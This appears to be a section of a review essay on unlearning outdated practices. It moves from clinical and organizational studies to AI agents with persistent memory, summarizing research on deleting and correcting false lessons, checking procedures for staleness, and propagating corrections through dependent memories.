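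Replacing an old practice with a new one is harder when the new one takes more work. For nearly four decades, American clinicians learned to tell mothers with HIV not to breastfeed. In 2023, a guideline replaced this rule with individual counseling, support and a decision made together with the mother. *Unlearning prohibition* argues that clinicians have to suppress a quick, automatic response while learning a slower one, in institutions that trained and rewarded them for following the old rule. This is plausible, but a trial would have to show that addressing the automatic response works better than explaining the new guideline well.

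### Removal, substitution and persuasion compared

Persuasion has a large body of randomized evidence, since about half of the 227 trials included education. Cue removal has a detailed theory but discouraging laboratory results. The evidence for substitution is encouraging but harder to judge. Participants in Schüffler and colleagues' study rarely performed changed steps the old way, but everyone in the factory experiments had a new routine to follow, so there was no comparison with people who had to stop a practice without a replacement. A fairer comparison would randomly assign hospitals to persuasion, substitution, both or neither.

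Less is known about how long the effects last. The median follow-up in the 227 trials was 305 days when researchers randomized whole groups, such as clinics, and 274 days when they randomized individuals. This is long enough to rule out an improvement that lasts only a few weeks, but it may not cover what happens after the feedback or prompts end. Research on extinction predicts that the old practice will then tend to return, because the doctor is back in the setting where it began. A changed order form should last longer because it keeps working after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, which also means it can become outdated without anyone noticing.

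Each approach can also do harm. Pressure to change can provoke reactance, the anger and counterarguments that arise when people feel someone is limiting their freedom. Helfrich's model treats this as an important risk. Removing a test from an order form avoids the argument but also hides the test from a doctor whose patient needs it. A substitute practice can spread to patients who needed neither it nor the old one.

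Most trials could not detect the loss of useful care, because 85% measured the total volume of a practice and only 28% measured its low-value use. Suppose a clinic cuts its antibiotic prescriptions from 100 to 80. It may have dropped 20 unnecessary prescriptions, or 10 unnecessary ones and 10 that patients needed. Total volume falls 20% either way. Trials need to review individual cases or count complications to tell these outcomes apart, especially when the practice is sometimes right.

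### From clinicians to organizations

Most of these trials targeted decisions that one doctor can make alone, but an organization's routine usually involves several people, and each person's action prompts the next. For example, a doctor may stop ordering continuous monitoring while nurses still attach the sensor on admission and parents ask why the screen is off. The plan for the monitoring trial therefore includes interviews with parents and hospital staff. Kluge and Gronau expect groups to take longer than individuals to give up a routine, because every colleague who still follows it prompts the others to do the same.

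The 145 trials that randomized whole groups come closer to testing organizational change, but they had a median of only 24 groups. Patients in one clinic tend to get similar treatment, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. With m patients per clinic and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample is smaller by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 24 clinics, 50 patients in each and a within-clinic correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so the 1,200 patients provide about as much information as 348 independent ones. Such a trial could detect a large change in prescribing but would provide little evidence about which kinds of clinic changed and why.

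The results should apply best to practices that begin with one person's decision, such as approving a refund or ordering a part. They are a poorer guide to routines like the warehouse's, where a packer convinced the practice should stop still has a colleague waiting for the slip. Organizations do have an advantage over an individual doctor because they can change the form, the manual and the target for everyone on the same day.

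## Tests of correction and forgetting in agents

Deleting a faulty lesson from an agent's memory often doesn't end its influence, because the agent has already acted on the lesson and a model has written other memories based on the results. An agent with fixed weights gets information about past runs only from the text in its input, but that text can include these later memories.

### What remains after a deletion

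Deleting a false lesson leaves the trajectories it influenced in storage, so a model can infer the same lesson from them again and repeat the error. Wang and colleagues tested AutoRefine, which scores and prunes its lessons. In six of nine combinations of model and task set, it did worse than simply storing lessons, and it did better in only two. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so pruning may not explain the worse results.

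The leftover trajectories resemble the printed slips that can revive an old routine in a warehouse, except that a trajectory contains the steps themselves, while a slip only reminds a packer of steps they already know. An agent can therefore forget more completely than a packer if someone finds and deletes every trace. Cloos and colleagues changed their agents' behavior by erasing every mention of an item from both memory files.

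Ordinary use leaves many traces to find. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. The paper also found that version 2.2.1 of the memory system Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model could still recover after a record was deleted. The researchers gave an agent an invented secret, built a summary of its records and then deleted the record containing the secret. When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B gave the secret in about two-thirds of cases, while a matched agent that had never received the secret never gave it. This is hardly surprising, because the summary copied the records word for word. In a harder version, the memory held the secret only as three parts in separate records, and three models still put it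 together in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery stopped when the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that had drawn on the deleted record, which they could do because the benchmark kept a complete list of those summaries.

A preference that only affects an agent's choices is harder to trace than a secret. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an agent learn during a session that a user wanted to avoid one of two similar providers. The user then withdrew the preference, and the agent had to choose a provider.

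| Method of forgetting | Agent still avoided the provider |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 100% |
| Remove the original text from the session | 80% |
| Restart without the preference | 32% |
| Return to just before the preference and replay the later steps | 32% |

The 32% is the rate for an agent that never knew about the preference, so only restarting and replaying removed the preference's influence. Removing the original text left the model's own paraphrases of it in its notes. The agent never mentioned the preference when it chose, so a search of its answers would not have revealed a problem.

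If the information arrives at step τ of a session with T steps, exact removal can require recomputing

T − τ + 1

steps. For a preference that arrives at step 90 of 100, that is 11 steps. For one that arrives at step 5, it is 96. Replaying also can't reverse a payment the agent has already made. A false lesson that enters memory early is likely to be expensive to undo for the same reason, since almost everything the agent has done since then may depend on it.

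### Lessons that need unanimous approval

Keeping false lessons out of memory may take less effort than correcting them later. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called EDV (execute, distill and verify). It targets what they call the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes a mistake and then writes a lesson that justifies it. In their example, an airline's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries to do so, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it took its steps in the wrong order and stores the advice to reorder them and try again. This closely fits superstitious learning, because the agent has misjudged why it failed.

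EDV has three stages:

1. Two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four trajectories and writes one to three lessons, including when each applies.
3. The two models that attempted the task review each lesson separately, and the software stores it only if both approve.

The models are given the task's rules and the feedback from its tools, but not the correct answers. They judge each lesson by the existing trajectories, without testing it in new runs. Zhu and colleagues then froze the finished memory and gave it to a single model, MiniMax-M2.1. They compared EDV with simpler designs on customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, on web navigation and on the use of software tools.

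| Design | Customer service, same tasks | Customer service, new tasks | Web navigation, correct steps | Tool use, score | Lessons that justified an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 76.4% | 76.4% | 31.6% | 51.6 | Not applicable |
| Self-reflection on one run | 77.7% | 76.5% | 32.4% | 52.5 | 22% |
| ReasoningBank, one run | 79.0% | 77.9% | 33.4% | 53.7 | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, four runs | 82.3% | 81.1% | 37.0% | 55.7 | 11% |
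| EDV | 86.6% | 85.1% | 39.8% | 58.1 | 5% |

The column for new tasks is the most informative, because in the other tests the agent returned to tasks that had produced its lessons. On new tasks, self-reflection barely helped, while EDV gained 8.7 points. In web navigation, every design completed fewer than 5% of whole tasks, so the gains there are mostly in single steps.

The last column comes from retail tasks with at least one failed run. Three people labeled the lessons without knowing which design had produced them. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons each design stored, so we can't tell from EDV's lower rate whether it stored fewer bad lessons in total.

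Most of EDV's advantage seems to come from the stages before the vote. The success rate on the retail tasks was 82.9% for self-reflection on one run, 87.1% for EDV without the vote, and 88.6% for full EDV. Adding the same kind of vote to ReasoningBank with four runs raised its success rate only from 86.0% to 86.4%.

The vote was nevertheless good at finding false lessons. In one pool of proposed lessons, 20% were false. One reviewer rejected 60% of the false lessons and the other rejected 68%. If their mistakes had been independent, about 13% of them would have passed both reviews, and 12% did. The second reviewer was therefore a real check on the first, unlike the manager in Anthropic's shop, which ran on the same model as the agent it supervised. Requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson also excluded 18% of the correct ones.

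A false lesson already in memory could still influence the vote. The reviewers' instructions put retrieved lessons in the same field as the official rules, so a reviewer might treat a false lesson as a rule.

### Removing a lesson or correcting it

Zhu and colleagues then tested what happens when a false lesson gets into memory. They chose new retail tasks for which the agent would normally retrieve a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. They kept, removed or corrected the lesson and left the rest of the memory unchanged. Each version had 60 runs.

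| Version of memory | Repeated the error | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| False lesson kept | 50% | 40% |
| False lesson removed | 30% | 55% |
| False lesson corrected | 20% | 65% |

Removing the lesson clearly helped in these cases. The error still occurred in 30% of runs, which suggests that the model often makes it even without the lesson and that deletion alone could not eliminate it. Correction did better still, but the error recurred in only six fewer runs than with removal, a difference that could be due to chance. The 60 runs may also include several attempts at the same task, which would make all the differences less certain.

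Because the memory was frozen, the agent could not form new lessons from runs that followed the false one. The experiment therefore shows how much deletion helps before an error has spread to other lessons. A working agent that had followed the false lesson for months might benefit less from deleting it.

### Checking the conditions behind a procedure

A vote can't protect an agent from a procedure that was right when stored and later became outdated. SkillGuard, the monitor described in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, checks whether a procedure is outdated before the agent uses it. Looking for changes in everything a procedure mentions would cause too many false alarms. For example, the release of an incompatible package version may matter if the procedure installs version 2.1, but not if a comment only says that version 2.1 was current when the procedure was written.

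SkillGuard first searches a procedure for package versions, web addresses, settings and other references to the outside world. A language model adds conditions that the text only implies, such as the expected format of a response, and labels each item as operational if the procedure depends on it or incidental if it doesn't. SkillGuard then checks only the operational items against a list of known changes or against live sources such as package registries.

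The accompanying benchmark, DriftBench, pairs procedures with changes in their environment. It has 174 generated changes that should cause an alarm, 107 real ones and 599 controls that should not. In 250 of the controls, a value changes but the procedure still works. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the controls, so its true false alarm rate for such cases is probably below 0.6%. A monitor that checked values regardless of whether the procedure depended on them raised false alarms 40% of the time.

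However, SkillGuard missed many real problems. It detected 76% of known changes with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. When it scanned 49 real procedures without a list of changes to look for, it flagged 12 of the 22 that people had identified as outdated. It also flagged two others, which a later review found were outdated too. A warning from SkillGuard is therefore worth acting on, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a procedure still works.

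A model can also use a failed condition to identify what to repair. The table shows how often a model fixed an outdated procedure with different kinds of help.

| Help given to the model | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Told only that the procedure is outdated | 10% |
| Given a plain description of the change | 60% |
| Given the failed condition | 78% |
| Three rounds of self-correction | 80% |

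The last three rates do not differ significantly in this sample. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer SkillGuard's format over a plain description, though it supports telling the model what changed. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the procedure and the old one did not. Nobody ran the repaired procedures to see whether they worked. A model that knew only that something was outdated would often have had no way to know the new value, so its 10% success rate was almost inevitable. Login changes were especially difficult, and SkillGuard repaired none of the three examples reported for one model.

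SkillGuard also can't detect a competency trap or a superstition, because all of a procedure's conditions may still hold even if the procedure is inferior or includes a useless click.

### Passing a correction on to other memories

One failed condition can affect several memories. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which memories depend on which others. Suppose an agent remembers that a hotel has rooms, then learns that it is sold out. The system marks the old memory as superseded, a recommendation based on it as needing verification, and a booking plan based on that recommendation as only of historical interest. A memory about a similar hotel stays active because it doesn't depend on the changed fact.

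PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, while the best alternative made 29. Without the step that passes corrections along, PACMI made 11 errors. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057), so the results don't show that this step caused the improvement. Removing a separate check for questions that assumed an outdated fact had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy from 99% to 83%.

The benchmark also supplied the links between memories, which a working agent would have to find for itself. Each case had only six old memories, and the answering model saw up to five entries at a time, nearly always including the new fact. Passing corrections along might matter more in a large memory, where the model could retrieve an outdated recommendation without seeing the fact that undermines it.

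PACMI's results are stronger evidence for labeling old information and keeping it. PACMI answered every question about the past correctly, while a system that rewrote memories in place answered 42% correctly. When Wang, Liu and colleagues stopped PACMI from preserving historical information, its score fell to 36%.

The same approach could be used against error reproduction if the software recorded which lessons the agent had in view during each run. When a lesson was found to be false, the software would then flag the runs that had used it and any lessons based on those runs. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if the system also removes everything derived from the deleted item. That standard is sensible for private information, but applying it to a false lesson could discard sound evidence, because a run that followed bad advice about one step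 may still be informative about the others.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Only 66 dealt with forgetting, and only 27 with any way of reversing the effects of a bad record. Corrections to a record rarely reached the summaries and skills derived from its old value.

### Revising and retiring procedures

In *Memp*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) claim to deprecate old procedures as well as add new ones. Their formula for updating memory includes deletion, but none of the three update rules they tested removes a stored procedure. One adds procedures from every run, one adds them only from successful runs, and one revises a procedure after it leads to a failure. Revision worked best. After the last group of tasks, it scored 0.7 points higher than the next-best rule and used 14 fewer steps.

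Memp revises only a procedure that has just failed, using the failed trajectory and the benchmark's record of whether the run succeeded. This may explain why Memp's results seem to conflict with the experiments in which rewriting lessons did the most damage, since repeated rewriting can damage lessons that were working well.

Memp's procedures improved some results and worsened others. In simulated household tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 42% to 78% when it had both trajectories and written procedures. In travel planning, the same memory lowered the rate at which GPT-4o met strict requirements from 12.9% to 9.8%, although its plans became more sensible by other measures.

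Other systems do delete stored entries. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) removes an entry if the agent has retrieved it often but seldom succeeded afterward, much like the rule that Xiong and colleagues found to depend on an accurate judge. Such a rule can remove a procedure that keeps failing, but it does not free an agent from a competency trap, because it will keep a procedure that succeeds 75% of the time even if another method could reach 90%.

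Retiring memories by date or status can delete ones the agent still needs. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) tested a rule that deleted archived memories labeled as neither ongoing nor historical, except for diagnoses. Only 42.3% of the memories it removed were safe to forget, and it deleted 264 of the 617 that the agent was never supposed to forget. It is better to use dates to decide which memories to check than which to delete.

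### How far organizational remedies carry over

Several of these designs resemble remedies from the research on organizations.

| In organizations | In agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Managers compare accounts of a finished deal | EDV compares runs and puts lessons to a vote | The reviewers judge their own runs |
| Banks learn from varied acquisitions | Different models attempt the same task | The methods vary, but the task doesn't |
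| A new default replaces an old medical practice | A corrected lesson replaces a false one | An agent may follow the new text without any practice |
| Regular reviews and new staff challenge old routines | Software retires entries by status or results | The software may never consider an alternative |
| Managers reserve resources for exploration | APEX pursues untried milestones first | APEX may soon drop a method that starts badly |

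Among these approaches, outside review has the best evidence in agents, although the review was only partly from outside: the model that writes EDV's lessons did not attempt the task, but the models that vote on them did. Zollo's banks also benefited from written tools and varied experience, and in both cases the evidence cannot separate the effect of review from the effects of what came with it. Substituting a corrected lesson did at least as well as deleting the old one in both agents and health care, but a developer can do this only after finding out what the right lesson is.

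Agents differ from companies in ways that mostly make agents easier to test and correct. A researcher can copy an agent's memory, change one lesson and run both versions on the same task, whereas nobody can run Facit again with different managers. A developer can also try a correction on a copy before applying it to the working agent, which makes caution much easier than it is for a company.

Agents also have no careers or factions to protect when someone deletes one of their procedures, unlike Facit's managers and the naval officials in Washington, who defended the methods they knew. Removing the people who defend a routine should therefore matter less as a remedy, though the people who run an agent may still defend a procedure they designed.

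Instructions to forget may work less well on agents than on people. They helped people in the air traffic control experiments, but Yao and colleagues' agents still avoided the provider every time. The tasks were very different, but a developer should not assume that telling an agent to ignore a lesson works as well as removing it.

### Remedies that remain untested in agents

New leadership had the most support in the case studies of organizations, but no one has directly tested its equivalent in agents. A researcher could give a new model the old model's false lessons and see whether it follows them more or less than the old model did. Fang and colleagues transferred GPT-4o's procedures to a smaller model, which then completed 5% more travel-planning tasks, but they were testing useful procedures. *REM* (2026) found that the same stored experience that helped coding agents of middling ability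 lowered the scores of the strongest ones by several points. It recommends a short trial without memory for each new model, which would also be a reasonable way to decide whether it should inherit the old model's notes.

Staff turnover, which kept March's simulated group from settling permanently on shared errors, could also be tested in agents. A team with a shared memory could include a few agents that work without it and report what they find. Tan and colleagues restarted a whole team, which is a more drastic change and doesn't show how many newcomers would be enough.

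Feedback could also compare an agent with other agents, as some feedback compares doctors with their colleagues. For instance, it could show that the agent uses a workaround in 90% of its runs while other agents use it in 10%. This might expose a superstition that never causes a failure. It would help less if all the agents ran on the same model and had the same habit.

It is also unclear whether an interruption leads an agent to reconsider more than the part that broke, as new equipment led factory workers to do. SkillGuard instead focuses the repair on the failed condition. A developer could instead respond to each failed condition by having the agent try the task without the stored procedure and comparing the results.

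The most important missing test may be whether a deleted lesson returns. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an audit of what remains in agents' memories after deletion did not test whether the information came back over time. A researcher could test this by running three copies of an agent for several hundred tasks. The first would have a false lesson deleted but keep the trajectories it had influenced, the second would have both deleted, and the third would start with neither. If the lesson returned only in the first copy, the trajectories would have caused its return.
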